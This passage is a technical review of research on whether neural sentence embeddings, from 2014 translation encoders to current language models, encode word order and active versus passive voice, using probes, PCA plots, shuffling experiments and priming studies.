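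Word vectors alone could explain the matching structure in the John and Mary panel, since replacing "admires" with "respects" adds the same difference to a bag of words whichever name comes first. In the card panel, the matching structure means that in each cluster, the passive has roughly the same position relative to its two active paraphrases. Changing the voice, or adding the words that go with the passive, would then shift the vector consistently. This makes the clusters more convincing, but it also suggests that the vectors contain a regular trace of voice that a probe might detect.

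### Numbers that would settle more

Sutskever and colleagues don't report how much of the variance the two components explain. This omission matters most for the claim that changing the voice hardly moves the vector. A PCA plot can make vectors look closer together than they are, but not farther apart, so the plot is better evidence that reversing the roles does move the vector.

The caption suggests that the axes come from the plotted phrases. If each panel has its own axes, calculated from its six phrases, the plot omits at most three directions, and none of them can have more variance than the vertical axis. If the points formed tight clusters along a single line, the vertical axis would have little variance, so the missing directions would too. In the card panel, however, the vertical axis runs from −20 to 15 and the horizontal one from −15 to 20. If the points fill that frame, both directions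 have substantial variance, and each missing direction might have nearly as much. The plot could in principle show as little as 40% of the total variance, as it would for six equidistant points.

There is also no baseline, such as the same phrases processed by an averaging encoder or by the network before training. An untrained recurrent network also depends on word order, so the split in the first panel might come partly from the architecture alone. An untrained network is less likely to produce the card panel, since there is no evident reason for random weights to place a passive close to its active paraphrase, and this would be easy to check.

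A count over a few hundred verbs and pairs of people would help more than either, because it would show how often a passive lies nearer to its active paraphrase than to the active phrase with the same subject. The picture has only two passives, both with the same verb. Sutskever and colleagues say it shows some of the representations, and they call the evaluation qualitative. They don't report how they chose the phrases, whether they tried others, or which of their trained networks produced the vectors.

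The phrases are also of a kind in which changing the word order reverses the meaning. *Learning Distributed Representations of Sentences from Unlabelled Data* (2016) compared models that take account of word order with bag-of-words models, which ignore it. On tasks where a classifier was trained on the sentence vectors, their average scores were 76.3 and 76.6. On tasks that used the vectors without such training, the bag-of-words models scored higher, at 0.55 to 0.42. Two possible explanations given in the paper are that sentences whose meaning depends critically on order are relatively rare, and that the tasks hardly tested for sensitivity to order. On either explanation, a network can distinguish John admiring Mary from Mary admiring John and gain little from it on the usual tests.

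### Larger maps from the same period

Earlier in 2014, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues had mapped the vectors of a related network on a much larger scale in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their encoder turned an English phrase into 1,000 numbers, from which a decoder produced French. They used the network mainly to score pairs of phrases for a conventional translation system, which raised its BLEU score from 33.3 to 33.9.

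Cho and colleagues made the map by taking 5,000 random phrases of four or more words and projecting their vectors into two dimensions with a fast version of t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours together. They then enlarged three regions: one contained mostly phrases about lengths of time, another contained countries and regions, and the third contained phrases with similar syntax. They concluded that the vectors capture both semantic and syntactic structure.

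Sampling 5,000 phrases at random largely avoids the problem of hand-picked examples, although Cho and colleagues still chose which regions to enlarge. The map is less useful for studying word order. Phrases about lengths of time tend to share words such as "days" and "years", so a bag-of-words model would probably group many of them too. Cho and colleagues' network does distinguish reordered phrases because it is recurrent, but a random sample will contain few such pairs from which to judge the size of the difference.

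In *Visualizing Representations*, Christopher Olah (2015) made a t-SNE map of sentence vectors from Sutskever and colleagues' translation model. He took the network's state just after the end of the English sentence, as in the 2014 picture, and was surprised to find the state "dominated by the first word". Some clusters divided further by the second word. For example, sentences that opened with a quotation mark split by whether the next word was "I" or "We". Sentences with similar openings, such as "This" and "That", sometimes mixed.

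Olah suggests two reasons for the first word's influence. When the network finishes reading the English sentence, it is about to produce the first French word, so its state may emphasise whatever that word requires. The first word may also be the hardest to translate, because for every later word the decoder can use the French it has already written. The first word's position in the input can't be the reason, because this earlier version of the model read English in its normal order, which put the first word furthest from the end of the input. In the later networks that read backwards, the first word was nearest the end, which might have strengthened its influence.

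Olah's finding makes the first panel of the 2014 picture much less impressive. The panel groups sentences by whether they describe John's feelings or Mary's, and a vector dominated by the first word would produce the same groups. This explanation doesn't fit the card panel. Each cluster there has one sentence starting with "I", one with "she" and one with "in", so a vector dominated by the first word should have produced three pairs instead of two clusters.

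If the card panel came from a network that read English backwards, that difference between the networks may explain why the results differ. Both results could also hold for a single network. Ordinary text rarely contains two paraphrases of the same sentence, so a map of ordinary sentences can show only which unrelated sentences are closest, and those may well be the ones that begin alike. The nearest neighbour of "I was given a card by her in the garden" could be "she gave me a card in the garden", but in a map without that paraphrase, the first sentence could still land among unrelated sentences that start with "I".

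## Testing whether sentence vectors record word order

A probe can test for word order using any sentence with two different words, by predicting which comes first, so researchers can run the test on as many sentences as they like. Testing for word order with a map of sentence vectors requires the same sentence in two different orders.

### Which word came first?

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) built a test of this kind from 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, 150,000 of them for training. They picked two words at random from each sentence and gave a classifier the sentence's vector and a vector for each word. The classifier had to predict whether the first word it was given came before the second in the sentence. Each sentence supplied one example in the right order and one in the wrong order, so guessing scores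 50%.

The classifier had a hidden layer, and for this task it needs one. From a sentence vector $s$ and word vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, a linear classifier would compute the score

$$u \cdot s + v_1 \cdot w_1 + v_2 \cdot w_2 + b$$

Swapping the two words changes this score by $(v_1 - v_2) \cdot (w_2 - w_1)$. This change doesn't depend on the sentence vector, so the sentence vector can't help a linear classifier tell the two orders apart. A classifier with a hidden layer can combine the three vectors and, in effect, look up the two words in the sentence vector.

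Adi and colleagues compared a bag of words with an LSTM autoencoder, which learns to compress a sentence into a vector and then reproduce the sentence from it. They tested both encoders at vector sizes from 100 to 1,000 numbers. With 1,000 numbers, the classifier got 91% of the pairs right using the autoencoder's vectors. It got 70% right using the bag-of-words vectors, even though these are identical for every order of the same words.

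### How an average can score 70%

The classifier also receives the two words, and some English words tend to come before others. "He" usually precedes "yesterday", for example. To measure how much this helps, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the classifier on the word pairs alone. The bag-of-words score fell by only about 3 points, while the autoencoder's fell substantially.

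The remaining 3 points don't require any record of order either. The words "man" and "dog" can come in either order, but if the bag also contains "bit", the dog probably came first, and if it contains "fed", the man probably did. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to make this kind of inference on a larger scale, finding the most likely order for a bag of words. Shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in a standard set of language tests, but scores fell little or not at all when the language model first put the words back in a likely order.

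Shuffling the sentences before encoding them removes these clues. In a shuffled sentence, any two words are equally likely to come first, whatever the other words are, so a classifier can only beat 50% if the sentence vector records the actual order. Adi and colleagues repeated the test this way, with encoders that had learned from natural sentences:

| Input to the classifier, besides the two words | Natural sentences | Shuffled sentences |
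|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 67% | 50% by construction |
| Bag-of-words vector | 70% | chance |
| Skip-thought vector | 81.1% | 76.5% |
| LSTM autoencoder vector, 1,000 numbers | 91% | slightly lower |

Skip-thought is a recurrent encoder trained to predict the sentences before and after the one it reads. Its score drops by 4.6 points on shuffled text, but this doesn't necessarily show a loss of information about order. On natural sentences, the word pairs alone probably account for around 67%, as they did in the bag-of-words test, so the vector adds about 14 points. On shuffled sentences, the vector accounts for all 26.5 points above chance. Shuffling also lowered the accuracy of a probe for sentence length from 82.1% to 68.2%, and Adi and colleagues conclude that skip-thought's encoder is specialised for natural text. The autoencoder's results for length and word content hardly changed.

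The autoencoder's vectors thus record word order even in sentences that no one would write. A probe could recover most of the order from the vectors of shuffled sentences, although the autoencoder's own decoder reproduced those sentences poorly, with a BLEU score of 8.2 compared with 32.5 for natural sentences.

At 91% accuracy, about 17 of the 190 word pairs in a sentence of 20 different words would still come out in the wrong order. Only 19 of those pairs are adjacent words, so the test hardly measures whether a vector distinguishes "you are" from "are you". The test also favours the encoders, because Adi and colleagues took the sentences from the encoders' training data.

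### Detecting two swapped neighbours

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) objected to giving the classifier word vectors, since these add information that isn't in the sentence vector. Their bigram shift test uses the sentence vector alone. Half the sentences are intact, and the other half have two random adjacent words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?" The classifier, trained on 100,000 sentences from books, has to tell which sentences are intact.

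People got 98% right on this task and bag-of-words vectors 50.8%, which is close to guessing. A simple classifier that used the frequencies of word pairs, without any sentence vector, reached 63.8%, because a swap often creates an unlikely pair. Conneau and colleagues tested several encoders before and after training, and the results for English–French translation were:

| Encoder | Before training | After training on translation |
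|---|---|---|
| LSTM, final state | 49.8% | 62.3% |
| LSTM, largest value of each number across all words | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| Convolutional network | 62.0% | 67.9% |

The best encoder of all, a convolutional network trained to output grammatical trees, scored 83.6%.

The LSTM in the top row is the model most similar to the 2014 translation network, and it did slightly worse than the frequencies of word pairs. It learned from fewer sentence pairs than that network (about 2 million instead of 12 million) and read each sentence in both directions, which worked better than reading in one. Still, its result is a reason not to infer from the pictures of John and Mary that such vectors clearly record every change in word order.

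The table also compares trained and untrained networks, which the 2014 picture does not. When the vector was the network's final state, all the probe's success came from training. When the vector instead kept the largest value each number reached across the sentence, random weights already achieved most of that success. Untrained vectors can score at chance and still depend on word order. Swapping two words changes the vector of nearly any recurrent network, but the probe succeeds only if ungrammatical sentences differ from grammatical ones in some consistent way.

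This explains why an autoencoder that used the LSTM's final state reached only 62.0% here, while Adi and colleagues' autoencoder reached 91% on their own test. The networks differ, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the tasks also require different information. For Adi and colleagues' test, the vector only has to record that "you" came before "are". Detecting a swap also requires either the vector or the probe to reflect which orders are normal in English. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) still uses bigram shift as one of its tasks for linear probes on the last-token vectors of large language models.

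### Pretraining on shuffled text

A different experiment removes word order from the training data. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. For one version they shuffled every training sentence so that no word kept its place. They then fine-tuned each model, training the whole network further on ordinary sentences for particular tasks. The shuffled model scored on average only 3.3 points below the normal one.

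Three of their tests show how much the results depend on the method. In PAWS, the fine-tuned model classifies whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. Bigram shift uses a probe on the pretrained model's vectors, without fine-tuning. The agreement test compares the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to singular and plural verbs when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

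| Pretraining text | PAWS | Bigram shift | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sentences | 94.5% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled sentences | 89.7% | 58.4% | 59.0% |
| Random words drawn by frequency | 58.6% | 57.4% | 65.4% |

On PAWS the shuffled model nearly matches the normal one, but on bigram shift it scores barely higher than a model never trained on real sentences. Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences can explain this difference, because the network can learn the word order it needs from them. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks, including PAWS. A fine-tuned model's score is therefore poor evidence of what its sentence vectors recorded before fine-tuning.

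The shuffled model wasn't entirely without order, as Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. They took the vectors that the models produced for two words of a natural sentence and trained a linear classifier to predict which word came first. It got 80% to 82% right with the normal model, 65% to 72% with the shuffled one, and 50% to 53% with a model that received no information about position. (A linear classifier can work here because each word's vector may itself reflect its position.)

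Some of this order came from the shuffling procedure. RoBERTa splits many words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before the split, so the pieces of each word stayed together in their natural order. The model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance when shuffled. Ravishankar and colleagues found traces of order in their own small models even when they shuffled after the split. These traces came from the relation between sentence length and vocabulary, and vanished when words were drawn at random from the whole corpus.

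Ravishankar and colleagues also added harder tasks. The shuffled model lost under 2 points on average on two of them, but it lost 8.1 points on a group that included reading comprehension and pronoun puzzles. In one puzzle, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) probed the shuffled model for grammatical links between words and found a considerable drop for every kind. The link between a passive auxiliary and its participle, as in "was saved", went from one of the easiest to recover to one of the hardest.

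Other tasks depend very little on word order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave language models worked reasoning with its words shuffled and had them extract the final answer. OLMo-3.1-32B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, was right 78.3% of the time. When the words were instead replaced with random ones, models scored at most 2.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Success at such a task therefore doesn't show whether a model's vectors record word order.

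### How current models respond to reordered words

Recent measurements mostly compare a text's vectors before and after shuffling. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) cut texts into blocks of eight, four, two or one words and shuffled the blocks. For T5, an older transformer, the cosine similarity between the average vectors of the original and shuffled texts was 0.906 with eight-word blocks and 0.729 with single words. For BERT, it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. For averages of T5's input vectors, which take no account of context, the similarity stayed near 0.90 at every block size.

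A pure average should keep a cosine of exactly 1, so the procedure probably changed something besides word order, such as how words split into tokens. If so, the first tenth of the drop may have little to do with order, and the further fall to 0.73 is more informative. The vectors from GPT-2 and RoBERTa moved less than those from T5 and BERT, but they don't necessarily record less about order, because a few very large numbers in a vector can keep the cosine high whatever the order.

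*ReverseEOL* (2026) compared text embeddings from the language model LLaMA-2-7B using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors arrange the same texts in the same way. CKA stayed above 0.90 when the prompt changed, but reversing or shuffling the text lowered it to between 0.67 and 0.71. Combining the embeddings of the normal and reversed text improved results on standard benchmarks. In a GPT-style model, reversing the text gives its opening words access to the rest of the text.

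Scrambling word order also has a larger effect than paraphrasing. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) computed the similarities between sentence vectors within each model, then correlated them across pairs of models. The correlation was 0.47 when both models received the same 750 sentences intact, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received the original words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched better than paraphrases, so the early vectors mostly reflected which words were present.

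This resembles the 2014 claim, but with a much larger sample and current methods. However, scrambling makes a sentence ungrammatical, and "Saved author the lawyer the" could have an unusual vector for that reason alone. Swapping agent and patient keeps the sentence grammatical and might change the vector far less. *SOL* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that the measured distance between collections of texts grew steadily with the share of shuffled words for four language models, including Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Inserting stray markers at the same rate had an effect of similar size.

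Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested models built specifically for search. They swapped two random words in each query, which turned "who plays the doc in back to the future" into "who back the doc in plays to the future", and measured how much the quality of the top ten results fell. On questions from the dataset NQ, quality fell by only about 3% for Contriever, an older BERT-style model, and by more for several retrievers built on large language models. The differences between models were smaller and less consistent on two other datasets.

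GTE was an exception among the newer models, with losses as small as those of the older type. Li and colleagues suspected that it was more stable because its tokens can draw on words to their right as well as to their left. They tested this by converting a small Qwen3 embedding model to draw on words in both directions, but the gains were limited and the cause remains unconfirmed.

A small loss is desirable here because the garbled query's purpose is still obvious. The same stability would be a fault for "flights from Paris to Rome", where swapping the cities changes which results are right. Li and colleagues' random swaps will seldom change a query's meaning in this way, so their results show how well retrievers tolerate disordered words, but not whether they use word order when it matters.

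*Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (Singh and Agarwal, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about what affects such distances. The distance between two sentences' embeddings correlated with the share of words that differed between them, at 0.61 for MiniLM and 0.56 for a Qwen model. For averaged word vectors, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.68. These figures suggest that shared vocabulary has a large influence on the distances. The correlation with the number of character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other was only 0.03 for MiniLM and 0.06 for Qwen. This doesn't show that the embeddings ignore word order, because replacing words with synonyms requires many edits too, not just reordering them.

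Whether an encoder responds to order may depend mainly on whether its training rewarded it for doing so. *Symphonym* (2026) gives a clear example with letters instead of words, using a recurrent encoder that matches place names across scripts. Training had taught the encoder to match "Lodnon" with "London" but had never included a scrambled name as a wrong answer, and the encoder barely learned to distinguish names from their anagrams. After the developers added scrambled names as wrong answers, only 5.0% of scrambles passed the threshold for a match, while 98.4% of names with two neighbouring letters swapped still did. Sentence encoders trained to match differently worded texts could have the same weakness, and similar training examples might fix it.

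### A direction that reverses with the order of facts

Order also matters between sentences. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave language models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", followed by a question about one of the people. Zhou recorded the model's state at the last token of the prompt, in a layer somewhat past the middle, and subtracted the state for the Alice question from the state for the Bob question.

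The difference could reflect the change of name or the move from the first fact to the second. Zhou's hypothesis is that the state $h$ for a question $q$ in a context $C$ is roughly

$$h(C, q) \approx c_C + a_{p(q)}$$

where $c_C$ depends on the context and $a_p$ depends only on the position $p$ of the fact that answers the question. With Alice's fact first, changing the question from Alice to Bob moves the state by $a_2 - a_1$. With Bob's fact first, the same change of question moves it by $a_1 - a_2$, which is exactly the opposite direction. If the state recorded the name instead, the direction would stay the same.

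The average difference between sentence vectors reversed direction when the word order changed. The cosine between the average differences for the two orders was −0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, −0.82 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the names changed but the order stayed the same, the cosine with the original direction was around 0.9 in all three models. Eleven other models showed the same signs, though the weakest reversal had a cosine of only −0.44.

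In these lists the second fact also contains the second name, so Zhou separated fact position from name position with lists that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of cases, the states for such questions were closer to the typical state for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position. The state therefore records the order of facts, which is coarser than word order. Rewriting a fact as "The apple is eaten by Alice" changes the order of its words but not its place in the list.

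Zhou also tested whether the models use this direction. If they do, adding the average difference between two positions to the state for a new list of four facts should make the model answer from a different fact. This happened 84.1% of the time in Qwen, 53.9% in Gemma and 36.2% in Llama, but at most 0.01% of the time with random directions of the same length. The fact's position explained 66% of the variance between questions in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama, so in Gemma a property that explained less than a third of the variance could still change the answer more than half the time.

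The effect depends heavily on the layer. In early layers, Zhou could read the fact's position from the state, but even replacing the whole state with the one for another question left the answer unchanged. In Gemma, the added direction worked in 44.3% of cases at layer 22, on a smaller set of prompts, and in none at layer 23, where the state increasingly contained the content of the answer. The arrangement also develops during training. In OLMo-2-7B, after 5 billion tokens, the direction followed the name, with a cosine of +0.98 between the two orders of facts. By 42 billion tokens the cosine was −0.61, although the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

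## Testing whether sentence vectors record voice

Unlike a probe for word order, a probe for voice needs labelled sentences. Passives are rare enough in ordinary text that the probe can score well by labelling every sentence active. Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) ran a voice probe on translation vectors in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, two years after the picture of the card sentences.

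### A linear probe on translation vectors

Shi and colleagues trained an English–French network of the same general kind as the one behind the 2014 picture. They ran 10,000 other English sentences through the encoder, which produced a vector of 1,000 numbers for each, and labelled each sentence active or passive by applying rules to its grammatical tree. They then trained logistic regression, a common linear probe, on the vectors of 9,000 sentences and used it to classify the remaining 1,000 sentences.

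The probe classified 92.8% of the 1,000 test sentences correctly. Answering "active" every time would have scored 82.8%, which means 172 of the sentences were passive. The probe made only 72 mistakes, so even if every mistake was a missed passive, it found 100 of them. Random variation in which sentences were chosen for the test could move the score by about 1.6 points either way, far less than the 10-point gain.

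A larger comparison added networks with other outputs:

| What the network writes | BLEU | Accuracy of the voice probe |
|---|---|---|
| French translation | 24.6 | about 95% |
| German translation | 12.6 | about 95% |
| Grammatical tree of the sentence | – | about 95% |
| The same English sentence | 89.1 | about 83% |
| The same sentence, shuffled before input | 88.8 | about 83% |

The German network translated badly, but a probe could read voice as accurately from its vectors as from those of a network trained to produce grammatical trees. Shi and colleagues also pruned the probes, repeatedly dropping the numbers with the smallest weights until only ten of the 1,000 remained. The voice probe lost little accuracy.

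### How voice can be decodable and hardly move the vector

These results may be compatible with the 2014 claim that translation vectors are "fairly insensitive" to voice, though they seem to contradict it. The probe's accuracy depends on how far voice moves a vector compared with the scatter in that one direction, while a distance or a PCA plot compares the move with the scatter in all directions together.

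A rough model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose each of the 1,000 numbers varies independently between sentences with a standard deviation of 1, and the passive adds a shift of length $\delta$ in one fixed direction. With 17.2% passives, voice then adds $0.172 \times 0.828 \times \delta^2$ to a total variance of 1,000. The best possible linear probe would do as follows:

| Shift $\delta$ | Accuracy with 17.2% passives | Accuracy with 50% passives | Voice's share of variance at 17.2% |
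|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 83.7% | 69.1% | 0.01% |
| 2.5 | 92.9% | 89.4% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 95.4% | 93.3% | 0.13% |

A shift of 2.5 is enough to match the 92.8% result. Two unrelated sentences would be about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$ apart, so making a sentence passive would move its vector about an eighteenth of that distance. Voice would account for less than a thousandth of the variance, and no ordinary PCA plot would show it. Like the voice axis in the eight-sentence example, it would be decodable but not prominent.

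The numbers in real vectors are uneven and correlated, so the true share could be much larger or smaller. The pruned probe's success with ten units doesn't determine the share either, because voice might also shift many of the other 990 units, which the probe didn't use.

Shi and colleagues neither refute nor confirm the 2014 claim. They didn't measure distances between paraphrases or reverse any roles, so their result can't show whether changing a sentence's voice moves its vector less than reversing its roles does. The 2014 network was also much larger than theirs.

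More importantly, the 2014 passives were paraphrases of active sentences about the same card, whereas ordinary passive sentences also differ from ordinary active ones in their verbs, topics and length. A probe can use anything that tends to accompany the passive to tell ordinary passive and active sentences apart.

### Why the autoencoder's vectors defeat the probe

In the first experiment, predicting voice from the English-to-English autoencoder's vectors was 82.7% accurate, with one fewer correct test sentence than always answering "active". Yet the autoencoder's decoder reproduced sentences at 89 BLEU, so someone could use it to turn a vector back into a sentence, then parse that sentence and usually identify its voice. Shi and colleagues mention this two-step method when they discuss recovering grammatical trees. The vectors must therefore contain information about voice, although the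 paper says elsewhere that these encoders don't learn to record it.

Logistic regression can miss such information completely. It estimates the probability that a sentence with vector $v$ is passive as

$$P(\text{passive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

If the weights in $w$ start at zero and $b$ is set to match the share of passives, the fit improves fastest when $w$ moves in the direction of $m_{\text{passive}} - m_{\text{active}}$, the difference between the average passive vector and the average active one. If the two averages are equal, no small change to $w$ improves the fit, and because the fitting problem has no separate local optima, no large change does either. The probe then predicts "active" for every sentence.

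For example, suppose active sentences have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and passive ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), but the product of the two numbers is always 1 for active sentences and −1 for passive ones, so a nonlinear decoder can distinguish them.

The score of 82.7% doesn't prove that the averages coincide, though. In the rough model, when only 17.2% of the sentences are passive, a shift of a full standard deviation raises accuracy by less than one point, too little to detect with 1,000 test sentences. With equal numbers of active and passive sentences, the same shift would give 69% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. The autoencoder's vectors could therefore contain a modest linear trace of voice that this test could not detect.

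Shi and colleagues recovered some structure from the vectors with a more flexible decoder. They froze each encoder and trained a new LSTM decoder on about 8 million sentences to write out the grammatical tree. They scored the trees out of 100 by how well their phrases matched the correct ones. The autoencoder's vectors scored 59, the French translation vectors 79, and the German translation vectors 80. These scores cover only trees with the right number of words, which for the autoencoder was about a third of the test sentences. On 569 mostly short sentences that every model handled, the autoencoder scored 71 and the French network 87.

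Nonlinear probes also did poorly on autoencoders in later studies. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used a classifier with a hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech from the encoder's state at that word. Always choosing the word's most common tag scored 89.9%. When the encoders were trained on 5 million sentences and the decoder received only the final state, the classifier scored 92.9% on the top layer of a translation encoder and 70.7% on the top layer of an autoencoder. The autoencoder nevertheless reproduced its input almost perfectly. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, trained an autoencoder that reached 99.9 BLEU, but predictions from its states didn't consistently beat a word-based baseline at identifying which kinds of phrase contained each word. In their networks the decoder had access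 to the encoder's state at every word, so it was less necessary for the encoder to summarise the sentence.

The demands of the two tasks may explain the difference. An autoencoder has to copy "was" as "was" whatever its grammatical function. A model translating into French typically has to produce "a été sauvé" for "was saved" but "attendait" for "was waiting", so its decoder benefits if the vector separates the passive from other uses of "was". None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

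Training on copying may also remove a trace that was there beforehand. In Zhang and Bowman's test, the top layer of an untrained LSTM scored about 90%, far above the autoencoder and only slightly below the translation encoder. When the classifier had only 1% of its training data, the untrained LSTM's score fell to 69%, while the translation encoder still scored 83%. This suggests that the classifier had been memorising combinations of neighbouring words. Shi and colleagues did not include an untrained network in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the voice result comes from learning to translate.

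### What the probe may be reading

A voice probe can do well just by detecting words such as "was" and "by". Shi and colleagues compared their probe only with a baseline that always answers "active", and a probe on bag-of-words vectors would have been a stricter test. Without that comparison, the 92.8% accuracy shows that something closely associated with voice is easy to read from the vector, but it could be just which function words the sentence contains.

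Chang and Rafferty give some reason to suspect such cues. They examined the 50 sentences whose phrase structure their translation encoders revealed best and the 50 whose structure they revealed worst. Sixteen of the worst sentences, but none of the best, left out a form of "be" or placed two noun phrases side by side, as in "Grant, the star baker". Infinitives and negations, which are marked by "to" and "not", were much more common among the best.

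Pairs of sentences with the same words but different voices would provide a sharper test:

- "The lawyer who was saved by the author called."
- "The lawyer who called was saved by the author."

The main clause is active in the first sentence and passive in the second. A bag-of-words probe would score exactly 50% on such pairs, so a probe that does better on another encoder's vectors must be using word order or structure. It might still rely on a shortcut, such as whether "was" directly follows "who", so the test would also need passives without "was" ("the author saved by the lawyer") and verbs that never appeared in the probe's training set. A control task that trains the probe on arbitrary labels would show how well it can score by memorising.

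These pairs also show a problem with the labels. Shi and colleagues labeled each sentence as either active or passive, but many sentences contain both active and passive clauses. If the label was based on one clause and the probe's answer on another, the mismatch would look like an error by the probe.

### Priming language models with passives

People who have just read a construction expect to see it again, an effect called priming. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, used a version of it to study voice without a probe. They took a trained LSTM language model, trained it a little further on 20 sentences with one structure $X$, and measured how much less surprising it then found 50 sentences with a structure $Y$:

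$$A(Y \mid X) = \text{surprisal of } Y \text{ before} - \text{surprisal of } Y \text{ after}$$

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the words. The two sets shared almost no content words, and Prasad and colleagues corrected for the fact that surprisal can fall further when it starts high. They tested 75 models of different sizes, trained on 2 to 20 million words.

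Four of their structures differ in voice and in whether they leave out the words that introduce the relative clause:

| | Full | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Active | the conspiracy that the employee welcomed | the conspiracy the employee welcomed |
| Passive | the conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee | the conspiracy welcomed by the employee |

In all four, the conspiracy comes first and is the patient, and the employee is the agent. Voice therefore varies while the roles and the first noun stay fixed, which is impossible in simple sentences about lawyers and authors. Training on one structure helped more with another in the same voice than with one that differed in both voice and form (full or reduced). Sharing only voice also helped slightly more than sharing only form.

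The models thus responded to something the two passive clauses share. It could be an abstract notion of the passive, but both clauses also contain "by" and put the employee after the verb. To measure the effect of shared function words, Prasad and colleagues repeated the procedure with models trained only on the 20 sentences. The fully trained models grouped clauses of exactly the same type, and clauses that matched in being full or reduced, more strongly than these baselines did. Prasad and colleagues report no such comparison for voice alone. The grouping also weakened as the amount of training text grew. Priming tests the model's predictions, so it shows that the network treats the passives alike but not whether any sentence vector records that similarity.

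An invented verb can make it easier to separate the effect of voice from familiarity with particular words. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tests "blorked", a verb that takes white things as its underlying subjects and red things as its underlying objects. After fine-tuning on active sentences only, the language models were consistently less accurate with the verb in passive sentences. People who had also seen only active sentences showed no effect of voice. Current models may handle the passives of familiar verbs partly because they have read so many of them.

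### English passives on the way into Chinese

Translation into Chinese is another reason to distinguish among passives. The most common Chinese passive, marked by the word *bei*, mainly describes unwelcome events, so "I was praised by my teacher" sounds better as an active sentence in Chinese. In *Semantic Prosody in Machine Translation* (Ma, Pastells and colleagues, 2025), Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated that sentence with *bei*.

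Ma and colleagues collected 900 English passives from fiction, with human Chinese translations. The translators had used *bei* for something negative in 476 of them and the active voice in the other 424. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three translation models on most of these pairs and trained a linear probe on every encoder and decoder layer to predict which voice the Chinese should have. Every input was an English passive, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting "was" and "by", but it could still do so by detecting unpleasant verbs. Its accuracy also doesn't show whether the encoder distinguishes English passives from actives.

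In two of the models, NLLB-600M and mBART50, probes on deeper encoder layers tended to be more accurate. Fine-tuning hardly changed probe accuracy on NLLB's encoder, but it raised the decoder average by about 4.5 points. It changed NLLB's translations much more, and the share of passives that should become active and were translated without *bei* rose from 35.6% to 59.3%. One reading is that the encoder already contained the relevant information and the decoder learned to use it.

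The sample is too small to establish that. The probe used 180 sentences for training and 45 for testing, so each test sentence changes the accuracy by 2.2 points. NLLB's vectors have 1,024 numbers, and a linear probe can almost always separate 180 training sentences perfectly in that many dimensions, whether or not the distinction is real.

### Voice inside large language models

Recent studies of larger models have examined voice in several ways, mostly without probing sentence vectors directly. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) comes closest to a direct probe. It describes a network that compresses sentences into a small layer, then uses that layer to solve puzzles made of sentence sequences. Changing the layer's units one at a time and observing the answers showed that a single unit separated active from passive sentences. The same unit tracked whether the subject was the agent or the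 theme (roughly, the patient). Voice determines the subject's role in most of those sentences, so the unit could represent either property or both, although the network also handled some active sentences with a theme as subject.

In *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, Noël (2025) measured how voice changes the pattern of attention, which transformers use to pass information between tokens. Noël treated the tokens as points and the attention between them as links, then calculated how strongly the links connect the whole sentence. In layers 2 to 5 of Phi-3-Mini, English passives lowered this measure by 0.446 compared with active sentences. French passives lowered it by 0.134, and the other 18 languages showed almost no change. The effects in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B were small.

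Across the 20 languages, the size of the change in Phi-3-Mini was closely related to how much worse the model predicted passive sentences, with a correlation of −0.976. English is such an outlier that it alone could produce most of that correlation, and some languages had only ten sentences per voice. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) describes a larger version of the test, with 200 matched pairs in each of ten languages and 12 models. A change in attention shows that a model processes passives differently, but not that its final sentence vector records the difference.

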